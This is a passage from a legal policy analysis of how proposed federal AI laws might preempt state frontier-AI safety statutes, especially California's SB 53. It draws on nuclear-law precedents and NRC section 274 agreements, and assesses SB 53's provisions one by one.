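Some work on a model, such as protecting its weights, continues after release. Thieves have as much reason to steal the weights the day after release as the day before, yet the June draft appears to preempt state security rules only before release. The draft also leaves unclear when the preempted period ends if a company uses a model internally before selling it. Its general definition of "deploy" requires making a model available to a third party, but the separate definition for the preemption section omits that requirement, so a state could argue that a model is deployed once the developer's own staff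 can use it.

### Four state rules

To compare the three approaches, suppose a state adopts four rules. Developers must test a model's hacking ability before release. They must protect its weights from theft. Companies offering chatbots built on a frontier model must stop the chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. Data centers must pay for the power lines and other grid upgrades they make necessary. No court has decided such a case, so the results in the table are inferences from the bills and the nuclear cases.

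| State rule | Field: preventing catastrophic harm | Field: models above 10²⁶ operations | Field: model development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking test | Inside if aimed at large attacks | Inside for those models | Inside |
| Weight security | Probably inside | Inside for those models | Inside before release, outside afterward |
| Child safety in chatbots | Outside | Inside if the field includes products built on the model | Outside, unless only retraining can satisfy it |
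| Data-center costs | Outside | Probably outside | Outside |

The hacking test is the most exposed to preemption. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the June draft would stop states from requiring tests before release, which follows from the draft's definition of development. If Congress reserved only catastrophic harm for federal regulation, the state might argue that its test was meant to reduce ordinary bank fraud. The developer would run much the same test for either purpose, so a court would have to examine why the state required it or how the rule affects developers' management of larger attacks.

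Weight security is also hard to separate from catastrophic risk. The June draft counts unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" even if nobody is hurt, which suggests that its sponsors see theft as part of the danger. But the draft preserves laws of general applicability, so a state could apply an ordinary data-security law to an AI company's files along with a hospital's or a bank's.

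A chatbot that encourages one child to commit suicide does terrible harm, but not on the scale that the definitions of catastrophic risk require. The child-safety rule is at risk of preemption mainly if Congress reserves all regulation of frontier models to the federal government, or if a court treats the rule as an indirect way of regulating how models are trained.

The data-center rule resembles the minimum wage laws in *English* because it affects safety only through a company's budget. States have also long regulated electricity, which helped California in *Pacific Gas*. A charge only on electricity used to train frontier models would be easier to challenge, particularly if the state set it high enough to discourage training.

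A statute can also combine these approaches. The preemption clause in the July FRONTIER Act lists catastrophic-risk duties. It would not expressly preempt a rule that a developer test its own model for hacking ability, but it would preempt a requirement to publish the results or hire an outside auditor. The child-safety rule would probably survive under the bill's exception for laws protecting minors. If Congress listed the duties it wanted to take over, it would not have to decide where safety ends.

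### When one safeguard serves several aims

A broader objection is that no definition can separate catastrophic risk from the other aims of AI law, because developers pursue all of them by changing the same model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, made a version of this argument against the June draft in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026).

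Companies that build on someone else's model usually cannot see its training data or change its weights. ARI therefore argues that if the model discriminates or encourages self-harm, only the developer can fix the cause. The training records may also be the only evidence of what went wrong, since even developers often cannot explain a model's answers. ARI concludes that a state that wants to protect workers, children or artists will end up regulating development, and that a federal ban on such regulation would also remove most of the states' power over harms unrelated to catastrophe.

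Measures to reduce catastrophic risk can also serve other aims. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests might stop it from helping both a terrorist and a teenager in crisis, and a hacking test can help assess the risk of both sabotage and petty theft. But two laws can require changes to the same model and still be distinguishable. A minimum wage law and a radiation shielding rule, for example, are distinguishable even though both raise a nuclear plant's costs.

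ARI also overstates how often a company has to retrain a model. It says that training a model differently is "the only way to comply" with many child-safety rules. A company can also filter its chatbot's answers, restrict children's accounts or direct users who mention suicide to a crisis line. These measures may work less well than better training, but a state law that accepts them does not require any change to the model.

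AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws. These laws treat catastrophic risk as a subject of its own. LawAI, a research institute, made a related point about AI policy in general. It wrote in comments on a draft California report that rules against algorithmic discrimination concern "a meaningfully different subset of systems, actors, and tradeoffs" than rules against cybersecurity threats. This difference supports separate laws, but it does not settle what happens when a child-safety law and a catastrophic-risk law require changes to the same training process.

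Courts could handle many of those cases by looking at the activity a law regulates. A law on what a chatbot may tell a child regulates a service, even if the company decides that retraining the model is the cheapest way to comply. ARI's objection is strongest where retraining is the only way to comply, and lawyers disagreed about that situation in 2026.

### A dispute over one word

Charlie Bullock, who supported much of the June draft, called its preemption of state AI laws "sweeping". He noted that no existing preemption statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating". The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which can cover any state law connected with a subject. But Bullock considered it broader than the federal spam law's "expressly regulates", which covers only state laws that name the forbidden subject. He expected courts to look at how a state law works in practice, as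 the Supreme Court did in *National Meat*, the slaughterhouse case.

On that reading, Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's law on automated decisions and a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It would also preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. He was less sure about Idaho's chatbot law and similar laws, which are written for the companies that operate chatbots but might be impossible to satisfy without changing the model.

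The newsletter *Out of Control* replied in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* that the clause was "extremely narrow". The missing word is "model". Bullock repeatedly wrote of "AI development", but the draft refers to the development of an AI model, which it defines as a set of numerical weights. A few companies build frontier models, while perhaps millions of people and businesses build systems that use them. State laws often call this larger group "developers" too, but most of their work would count as deployment under the June draft, and states could still regulate it.

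The newsletter has the better argument about Texas and Idaho. The Texas law concerns AI systems, and its enforcement provision bars the state from seeking civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. Idaho requires disclosures, procedures for users with suicidal thoughts and protections for minors, all of which an operator can provide without changing the model. The newsletter concedes that the draft might protect some model developers from Colorado's law but reasonably doubts that it would preempt the whole law.

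Bullock argues more convincingly that the clause reaches well beyond catastrophic risk. It covers "any artificial intelligence model", however small, although the federal safety duties apply only to frontier developers. The draft also treats anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as the developer of the new version, which would include a small company that fine-tunes a model for a companion chatbot. If a state law prohibited that company from training the chatbot to make children emotionally dependent, the clause would probably preempt that law even on the newsletter's reading.

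The sponsors' intentions are mixed evidence. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would preserve generally applicable laws on civil rights, workplace protection and child sexual abuse material. But the office also expected the draft to preempt AB 2013, which the newsletter concedes, and part of a California law on marking AI-generated images, video and audio. A company can add some of those marks after its model has produced an image, so the office may have understood "development" more broadly than the newsletter does.

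The remaining laws regulate a chatbot, but a company can obey them only by retraining its model. The newsletter expresses doubt that such a law would "specifically" regulate model development. The draft's findings support that doubt, since they describe the aim as preempting state regulation "specifically targeting" development. *National Meat* also helps Bullock less than it first appears to. California had banned the sale of meat because of how slaughterhouses produced it, so the comparable AI law would ban chatbots whose developers had not used a particular training method. A law against chatbots encouraging suicide regulates what the product does, regardless of how it was trained. A court could still side with Bullock if retraining were plainly the only way to comply.

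Bullock suggested amending the clause to cover only state frontier safety laws, and the July bill moved in that direction by listing catastrophic-risk duties. The dispute still matters for any later bill that tries to separate development from use.

### What a vague field would do

A broad and unclear preemption clause could displace laws that few people would call AI safety laws. ARI (2025) warned that that year's moratorium proposals might reach state rules on social media algorithms and data privacy. A court has to give an express clause some meaning and cannot simply decide that its subject is too vague to preempt anything. Until a court interprets the clause, companies have a reason to challenge ordinary consumer laws or delay complying with them.

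If Congress created a federal regulator without mentioning state law, vagueness about the reserved subject would probably help the states. A developer claiming field preemption would have to show which subject Congress had reserved. If the developer's definition also covered hiring software and chatbots for children, a court would have good reason to doubt that Congress had displaced so much state law without saying so. *Rice* and *Garcia* would support that doubt. The court might then find no occupied field and consider only whether particular state rules conflicted with federal ones.

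Uncertainty about the field's edge would not guarantee that result. An AEC lawyer had told Congress that nobody could define the edge of the nuclear field in practice, and the Eighth Circuit still ruled against Minnesota. Minnesota had regulated radiation from a licensed reactor, which was well inside any plausible version of the field. A court that inferred an AI field might likewise begin with the clearest case, such as a state law requiring that a very large model be tested before release for the ability to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. That law falls inside all three versions of the field, so the court could strike it down without deciding whether states may regulate chatbots or the security of weights after release.

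## Handing part of the field back to the states: section 274 agreements

Under the AEA, a state may regulate certain radiation hazards expressly for safety if it first signs an agreement with the NRC. Congress created this option in section 274, the 1959 amendment that also contains the savings clause behind the purpose test. Forty-one states now have agreements. If Congress occupied the field of AI safety, a similar provision could let California keep enforcing parts of SB 53 without having to argue that they served a purpose other than safety.

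### What a state can take over

The governor first certifies that the state has a radiation control program adequate to protect the public. The NRC must then find the program adequate and compatible with its own. If it does, the U.S. Code provides that it "shall enter into an agreement" with the state. The NRC's authority over the listed materials then ends in that state, and the state licenses and inspects their users under its own law.

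An agreement can let a state regulate three kinds of material. Byproduct material consists mostly of radioactive isotopes, such as those that hospitals inject for scans or use to treat cancer. Source material is uranium and thorium. Special nuclear material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, and a state can regulate it only in quantities too small to sustain a chain reaction. A state can choose to regulate only some of this material. The NRC's draft agreement with Indiana, for example, left out uranium mill tailings.

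Section 274(c) keeps reactors under federal control, along with imports and exports, disposal at sea, and the disposal of other materials that the NRC considers too hazardous to leave to states. The NRC also keeps authority over nuclear fuel plants and federal agencies' use of radioactive material. In September 2025 Connecticut became the 40th agreement state and took over 104 licenses, but the NRC kept authority over the state's two Millstone power reactors (Nuclear News, *Connecticut signs agreement with NRC for handling of nuclear material*, 2025).

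Indiana followed on September 24, 2026, and took over about 213 medical, academic and industrial licenses six days later. The agreement gives Indiana no authority over nuclear power plants, so it is doubtful that more state control could bring "more reliable and affordable power", as Governor Mike Braun said in the NRC's announcement, *Indiana Becomes 41st Agreement State, Takes Over Radioactive Materials Oversight* (2026). Wyoming widened its existing agreement in April 2026.

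Agreement states do most of the everyday licensing. In March 2026 they administered 14,916 of the country's 16,740 materials licenses, or about 89 percent, according to the NRC's *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses* (2026). California had the most, with 1,563. Indiana's agreement has since raised the share to roughly 90 percent.

States already regulate X-ray machines and other radiation sources that the NRC does not. A practical reason to sign an agreement is that one state office can then oversee all the radiation sources in a hospital, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Agreement States* points out. But in its *Agreement State Program Policy Statement* (2017), the NRC estimated that applying takes 2,750 hours and that maintaining an agreement takes 7,600 hours a year, roughly the working time of four people.

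### How far a state may be stricter

A state program is adequate if it gives reasonable assurance that the public is safe, and compatible if it avoids conflicts, duplication and gaps that would disrupt regulation nationwide. To judge compatibility, the NRC sorts its own rules into categories, which it describes in *Adequacy and Compatibility of Program Elements for Agreement State Programs* (2018).

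Category A contains basic radiation standards and scientific definitions, and Category B contains rules for activities that cross state lines. A state's versions of both must be essentially identical to the NRC's. Its Category C rules must achieve the same essential objective as the NRC's but may be stricter, provided they do not disrupt the national pattern. States can usually choose whether to adopt Category D rules. The last category covers subjects the NRC cannot hand over.

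A long dispute in New Jersey tested how much stricter a state could be. Shieldalloy, which made metal alloys in Newfield for about fifty years, had left some 65,800 cubic meters of waste containing uranium and thorium in uncovered piles near homes. It wanted to keep the waste there permanently and restrict access to the site. While the NRC was considering the plan, New Jersey applied for an agreement, which took effect in September 2009. Within two weeks the state told Shieldalloy that its plan was unacceptable.

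New Jersey's rules limited the dose to a future resident or worker on the site to 15 millirem a year, compared with the NRC's 25. A chest X-ray gives about 10. If the site's controls failed, New Jersey allowed 100 millirem and the NRC up to 500. Shieldalloy argued that the stricter rules were less safe, because they would force it to ship the waste to Utah and expose more people to radiation on the way.

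The D.C. Circuit struck down the transfer of authority twice. In *Shieldalloy Metallurgical Corporation v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2010, available on FindLaw), Judge Williams found that the NRC had not explained why it could not keep authority over this one site or how the company's application could proceed without disruption. According to an NRC memo on the 2013 ruling, the court accepted that the NRC may not keep a site just because the licensee asks, but found fault with how the agency read its own cleanup rule.

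The NRC explained its decision again, and the court upheld the transfer the following year. Sentelle (2014), in *Shieldalloy Metallurgical Corporation v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, held that New Jersey's stricter limits did not make its program inadequate or incompatible. Under its policy, the NRC had always sought protection "equivalent to, or greater than" its own, and it had placed the cleanup rule in Category C.

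Minnesota lost in court in 1971 because it had set stricter radiation limits than the federal government. New Jersey later set stricter limits for the same reason and won, because it had a section 274 agreement and Shieldalloy's site was not a reactor.

### How the NRC keeps control

About every four years, a team of NRC and state staff reviews each state program's staffing and training, the quality of its licensing and inspections, and its response to incidents. The NRC's own materials program gets the same kind of review.

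If a program performs badly, the NRC can put the state under heightened oversight or on probation. A draft of the NRC's directive, *Adequacy and Compatibility of Agreement State Programs*, shows that it has separate procedures for suspending and terminating agreements. Under section 274(j), the NRC may take back all or part of its authority if public safety requires it or if the state has not complied with section 274. It normally has to give the state notice and a chance for a hearing, but in an emergency it can suspend an agreement temporarily without either. A state that lost its agreement would be in Minnesota's position, with no authority to enforce its own radiation limits.

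### An agreement for AI

Congress could write a similar arrangement into an AI statute. The division below is hypothetical, based on section 274 and the kinds of duties in the 2026 bills.

| Task | Regulator | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the release of frontier models | Federal agency | Licensing reactors |
| Classified tests of weapons and hacking abilities | Federal agency | Matters of common defense and security, which the NRC may keep under section 274(m) |
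| Receiving and following up incident reports | Agreement state, which would inform the federal agency | Responding to incidents at hospitals and factories |
| Checking audits and inspecting developers | Agreement state | Inspecting users of radioactive materials |
| Setting safety duties for smaller models | Agreement state | Small quantities of special nuclear material |

An exact copy of section 274 would do little to preserve SB 53, because SB 53 regulates the largest developers of frontier models. Those models are the closest counterpart to reactors, and the NRC keeps authority over reactors no matter how competent a state is. To give California a role, Congress would have to hand over particular tasks involving frontier models, as well as the regulation of smaller models.

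Section 274(i) is a modest precedent. It lets the NRC arrange for states to carry out inspections and other functions in cooperation with it. California could inspect frontier developers under a similar arrangement, but it would be helping to enforce federal duties and would need further authority to impose duties of its own.

The boundary between frontier and smaller models would work like the limit on special nuclear material. But the nuclear limit depends on the physics of a chain reaction, whereas a model below a compute threshold might turn out to be very good at hacking. The federal agency would need a way to take over regulation of such a model quickly, perhaps through a security exception like the one in section 274(m).

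The federal agency would presumably also judge whether a state's program was compatible. This would worry states if the administration in office opposed state AI laws, as President Trump's has. The word "shall" in section 274 gives states some protection, and Congress could add a deadline for decisions. Courts could also review a refusal. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped requiring courts to defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so a court would decide for itself what "compatible" meant. But lawsuits are slow. The dispute over New Jersey's authority over the Shieldalloy site lasted five years.

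Even cooperative regulators disagree about the categories. When the NRC asked for comments on its policy in 2013, it received 45 on Category B alone, with widely differing interpretations of the category. States later complained that the agency had merged two policy statements without consulting them properly, and four commenters thought this unilateral action damaged trust. The NRC's official policy is to give agreement states "early and substantive involvement" in developing its rules, according to its list of joint working groups (NRC 2026).

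Whether California could keep stricter duties would depend on how the agency classified them. The agency would probably want a single definition of catastrophic risk, which would belong in Category A. It might put deadlines for incident reports in Category B, because one failure of a widely used model can affect every state. California could keep its 15-day deadline if the federal deadline was the same, but New York would then have to give up its 72-hour deadline. The contents of a developer's published safety plan would fit better in Category C, so California could require more detail than federal law did.

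An agreement clause could also hurt states that had no agreement. In the Minnesota case, Judge Matthes took the option of an agreement as evidence that states without one lacked the authority it would give them. A developer could make the same argument about an AI statute, and a court might accept it even if nothing else in the statute clearly showed that Congress had occupied the field. Congress could prevent that inference with a savings clause. It could also let a state's existing laws stay in force until the agency had ruled on the state's application. Otherwise, SB 53 could be unenforceable while California waited for a ruling, a wait that lasted about a year for New Jersey.

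### The California waiver and other models

The Clean Air Act gives California special treatment. In the 1960s California set the country's first limits on vehicle emissions because of smog in Los Angeles. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that carmakers began asking for national standards when New York and Pennsylvania considered their own rules. In 1967 Congress overrode state emission rules but let only California seek a waiver, and by then industry had learned that it could tolerate two standards but not more.

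The Environmental Protection Agency must normally grant a waiver if California reasonably finds that its standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones. The agency can refuse if California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards but not write their own.

This waiver system suits AI better than section 274 in one respect, because a frontier model, like a car, is a product for a national market. California could keep SB 53, other states could copy it, and developers would face at most two sets of rules. But a test based on local conditions would suit AI poorly, because a cyberattack using an AI model could happen anywhere, whereas Los Angeles had unusually bad smog. Waivers are also politically fragile. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions of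 Congress revoking three of California's waivers, including the one for its plan to phase out new gasoline-only cars by 2035, and California sued.

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, any state can run its own workplace safety program if the Secretary of Labor approves its plan, and the state's standards must be at least as effective as the federal ones. In *Gade*, the 1992 case that Judge Droney cited in *Shumlin*, the Supreme Court held that Illinois could not enforce its own training rules for hazardous waste workers because it had not obtained approval for them.

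The requirement to be "at least as effective" gives states more freedom than the NRC's Categories A and B. But a state that wants different standards for products in interstate commerce must show compelling local conditions and avoid unduly burdening commerce. If Congress copied that restriction into an AI statute, developers would argue that it covered their models, and California would face the same difficulty as under a waiver.

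A simpler option is to let states enforce federal rules without changing them, as Congress did with nutrition labels. California's officials could then investigate frontier developers, and nobody would have to decide whether the state's rules were compatible. But California could not require more of developers than Congress did.

David Beier, a former domestic policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore, proposed a different division in *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review in January 2026. He would give the federal government the main role in national security, cybersecurity and preventing biological and chemical weapons. States would keep control of data centers' local effects and of lawsuits over wrongs such as negligence and fraud. Beier calls SB 53 "a good start" but regards such laws as temporary, since a similar federal law could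 preempt them. His compact assigns subjects permanently and has no procedure for a qualified state to take over federal work, so it would probably leave California with little role in regulating catastrophic risk.

### Whether states could do the work

Few states have staff who could judge whether a frontier model might help someone build a weapon. States had long experience with X-ray machines before they signed agreements to regulate radioactive materials, but they have no similar experience with AI models. This supports Fu and Phillips-Robins' case for relying on federal expertise.

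Training is part of the answer. The NRC runs courses for state inspectors and license reviewers, and a federal AI agency could do the same. Some tasks also require much less expertise. A state office could receive incident reports, or check that an auditor was independent of the company it audited, without being able to test a model itself. These points answer the objection well for incident intake and audits, but only weakly for inspections, where an official has to recognize when a developer's safety tests are inadequate.

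The small number of frontier developers is a more serious problem. A state with hundreds of hospitals and factories can justify a permanent radiation program, but most states have no frontier developer. Covering smaller models would give states more to regulate, though it is unclear how many would need rules to prevent catastrophes.

With so few companies, each agreement could also become a negotiation about a single company. The NRC faced something similar in the late 1990s, when Oklahoma asked to leave five sites under federal control. The NRC refused because exempting individual licensees could create "an unwieldy and confusing pattern of regulation". Two years later, its staff recommended an agreement that excluded a category of material corresponding closely to the sites Oklahoma had wanted to leave out. A category of frontier models might likewise cover only one company in a given state.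 Congress could at least adopt the rule from the 2013 Shieldalloy decision, so that a developer could not choose its regulator by asking to stay under federal control.

Several of the leading developers are based in California, so a single agreement could cover much of the industry. This makes the arrangement more practical, but a program for fifty states then seems unnecessary. A provision for California alone, closer to the vehicle waiver, would do much the same with less administration.

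The last objection is that a model has no single location. A hospital's radioactive source normally stays in the hospital, and the state that licenses it protects mainly its own residents. But a developer may train a model in one state, run it in data centers in several others and sell access everywhere. If California's inspectors missed a dangerous flaw, people in Ohio could be harmed even though they had no say in how California ran its program.

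For activities that cross state lines, the NRC requires agreement states to adopt essentially identical rules. The same approach to AI would protect Ohio, but it would put most safety duties in Category B and leave agreement states little room to be stricter. Congress could instead give authority to the state where a developer does its safety testing, and have other states accept that state's inspections. A company might then move its testing to a state with a more relaxed regulator, an option Shieldalloy did not have with 65,800 cubic meters of radioactive waste. Federal minimum standards and regular reviews would reduce what the company gained by moving.

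## SB 53 under the purpose, activity and effect tests

Assume that Congress has occupied the field of frontier AI safety, has given California no agreement or waiver, and lets states regulate frontier developers only for purposes other than protection against catastrophic risk. Assume also that a federal agency controls how developers train, test, secure, use and release frontier models, much as the NRC controls the construction and operation of reactors. The three leading proposals of early December 2026 would not do this. Under these assumptions, the nuclear tests would apply to SB 53, and the argument from nuclear law would depend on its third premise, that SB 53's purpose is safety.

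That premise is true of most of SB 53 but not all of it. The duties to follow a safety plan and to report on catastrophic risk would probably be void, while the public computing project and the ban on retaliating against whistleblowers would probably survive.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

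SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk closely matches the one in the June House draft, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Like the July FRONTIER Act, it requires the harm to arise from a single incident. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer decides what to write about each. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

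A developer releasing a new frontier model must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by losing control of a model, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must send the office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

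SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of this or other provisions, but only from large developers.

A separate chapter of the Labor Code protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The law also creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research, but only once the legislature provides the money.

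### What SB 53 says about federal law

SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". New York's ban on radioactive discharges had a similar clause, but Judge Karas still held the whole ban void. SB 53 also does not apply if it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

For incident reports, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal rule, California will treat it as complying with the state's. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53.

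This provision would prevent duplicate reporting if the state and federal governments shared the field. If Congress had occupied the field, the provision could be preempted because it resembles Arizona's provision on alien registration. It would apply only to developers who chose the federal route, whereas Arizona gave immigrants no choice. But California's attorney general, like Arizona's prosecutors, could still penalize someone whom federal officials had decided not to pursue.

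### The laws in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Governor Hochul had criticized the original bill for imposing broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it closer to SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and lets a new state office add reporting requirements, but it contains no whistleblower protections. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures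 Act* has the same deadline and maximum penalty as New York's law and does protect whistleblowers. From 2028 it will require large developers to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Following an equivalent federal rule will satisfy the whole Act only if that rule also requires audits.

Both laws bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs. They are more exposed to preemption than SB 53 because they put a state condition on activities that the assumed federal agency would control. The condition is mild, since a developer who fails to file owes $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. Illinois's auditors would also examine a developer's internal controls and recommend improvements to its compliance procedures, which is closer to supervision than anything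 in SB 53.

### The evidence that SB 53 is about safety

California's legislators had no occupied federal field to avoid in 2025 and stated their safety concerns openly, unlike the legislators behind Vermont's and New York's nuclear laws.

The statute's findings are the best evidence of its purpose, because the courts in the Utah and Washington cases relied mainly on such wording. The findings state that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and refer to potential catastrophic risk "which this act aims to address". They also mention medical advances, consumer protection, competition and public trust. They declare an intent "to create more transparency", but the same sentence adds that "collective safety" will depend partly on developers taking due care.

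In *Shumlin*, Judge Droney asked whether a state's other stated aims explained what its law did. Consumer protection and public trust could explain why California makes developers publish information about their models, but not why it requires confidential summaries of internal risk assessments, which the public will never see. Those aims also do little to explain the law's focus on incidents that could kill or injure more than 50 people.

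The legislature's own analysis also points to a safety purpose. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), its report for the final Assembly committee hearing, describes transparency as "the means of ensuring safety and accountability". It discusses a classroom exercise in which MIT students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and a drug-design system that researchers modified to generate 40,000 potential chemical weapons. The committee's July analysis warned that a frontier model could "design the next pandemic". In *Pacific Gas*, Justice White relied on a California Assembly committee's report to find that the state's purpose was economic. A court that gave the *SB 53* report similar weight would find a safety purpose.

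The committee also lists changes legislators made to the bill to meet opponents' objections. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Nothing in the committee's account suggests that they also meant these changes to help the bill survive a preemption challenge, which was why Vermont had moved safety rules out of a bill.

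The revenue threshold makes SB 53 fit its safety purpose less well. Business groups complained that small companies could also build dangerous models and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. California might cite the threshold as evidence that the legislature had other aims, such as sparing smaller companies the expense. But a legislature that weighs safety against cost is still regulating safety, as the AEC was when it weighed reactor safety against industrial progress.

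Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the committee that SB 53 would show "that safety does not stifle success". On the day the governor signed it, Wiener spoke of guardrails "to understand and reduce risk", as quoted in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The first statement should count for more because Wiener made it before the final votes. A challenger could also search the debates more easily than Entergy could in Vermont, because the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) identifies the speakers, which the Vermont recordings often did not.

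Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, wrote that the law would help the state "protect public safety, cybersecurity, and national security". A governor's reasons are not necessarily the legislature's, although in *Skull Valley* the Tenth Circuit considered the Utah governor's remarks. The reference to national security would particularly help a challenger argue that California had entered an area of federal responsibility. Newsom accepted that overseeing AI safety requires working with the federal government, and expected California to align its law with any federal standards at least as protective as SB 53.

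The expert report behind the law is California's best evidence that disclosure was an aim in itself. Newsom requested the report after vetoing SB 1047, the more demanding 2024 bill. It compares AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it, and recommends "trust but verify". SB 53's findings endorse the report's principles, so a court could reasonably consult it. But the passages quoted in the committee's analysis recommend disclosure largely because it shows how developers manage risk. That makes disclosure a way to improve safety, much as the committee described it.

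A challenger might also cite Newsom's veto message, which said the state could not wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting. A court would probably ignore it because it concerned a different bill, much as White ignored Proposition 15.

SB 53's text already shows a safety purpose, so a court would hardly need the committee reports or the governor's statements. The law would therefore fail even under an objective approach that ignored individual legislators' statements. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk so similarly to the House bills that California and Congress would probably be pursuing the same kind of safety. Still, a law with a safety purpose can contain provisions with other purposes. The Second Circuit struck down only two provisions of Vermont's Act 74, so a court might also judge SB 53 provision by provision.

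### The provisions one by one

The table applies the combined test that Karas used in *Holtec*, under which a provision survives only if it passes both steps. No court has applied this test to an AI law, so the results below are inferences from the nuclear cases.

| Provision of SB 53 | Regulates a federally controlled activity? | Safety purpose? | Direct effect on safety decisions? | Likely result |
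|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implement and comply with a framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the developer chooses the safeguards | Void |
| Publish the framework | Arguably | Yes | Limited | Probably void |
| Transparency report: basic facts | Arguably | Mostly no | No | Probably stands |
| Transparency report: risk summaries | Arguably | Yes | Limited | Probably void |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | Arguably | Yes | Limited | Probably void |
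| Incident reports | Arguably | Yes | Limited | Probably void |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Probably not | Mixed | Limited | Uncertain |
| No retaliation against whistleblowers | No | Mixed | No, by analogy with *English* | Probably stands |
| Anonymous reporting channel | Arguably | Yes | Some | Uncertain |
| CalCompute | No | Mostly no | No | Stands |

The reporting duties are hard to classify because a report about an activity is not the activity itself. California could argue that it regulates only what developers tell the state, so its motive would be irrelevant under *Virginia Uranium*. But Virginia's mines were outside federal control, whereas SB 53's reports describe how developers manage models that the federal agency would already supervise. The Supreme Court also held in *Locke* that Washington could not require tanker operators to report accidents, even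 though reporting does not change how they run their ships. *Locke* concerned a different statute and a long federal history, so these conclusions are only probable.

Among the reports, the internal-use summaries are the hardest for California to defend. They go only to officials, who would use them to monitor catastrophic risk. Their effect on developers is modest, since this provision requires a summary of "any assessment" but does not require developers to conduct one. California has a better argument for the 24-hour warning, because police and emergency services may have to respond to an attack before any federal agency can. A court might treat that as ordinary emergency work. But the warning's purpose is to protect people from a dangerous model, so it could be preempted along with the other incident reports.

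The requirement to publish basic facts in a transparency report has a much better chance of surviving preemption. Customers have ordinary reasons to want to know which languages a model supports and which uses its developer forbids. Publishing these facts does not require the developer to make the model safer. A challenger could call the requirement a condition on release, since the developer must publish the facts by the time it releases the model, but the condition has little to do with catastrophic risk.

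The ban on misleading statements resembles ordinary fraud law. A developer can comply by telling the truth, without changing its safeguards. But the ban applies specifically to statements about catastrophic risk. To enforce it, the attorney general might have to prove how dangerous a model was, a question the federal agency would probably consider its own to decide. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would keep some of these disputes out of court, but probably not the serious ones.

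*English* supports the protection against retaliation because an AI developer, like General Electric, can avoid liability by not retaliating against the whistleblower. But North Carolina's law on emotional distress covered every kind of workplace and had no nuclear safety purpose, whereas California wrote this protection for people who warn about catastrophic AI risk. That difference would matter if a court treated managing safety staff as part of developing a model. If the court instead treated retaliation as an employment matter, which seems more natural, the state's motive would not count under *Virginia Uranium*.

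The anonymous reporting channel is more vulnerable than the ban on retaliation. A large developer has to create a process for handling reports of danger, send the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with its directors every quarter. The federal agency might want a different process. But SB 53 does not require the developer to adopt any particular safeguard in response to a report, so California could reasonably call the channel a workplace procedure.

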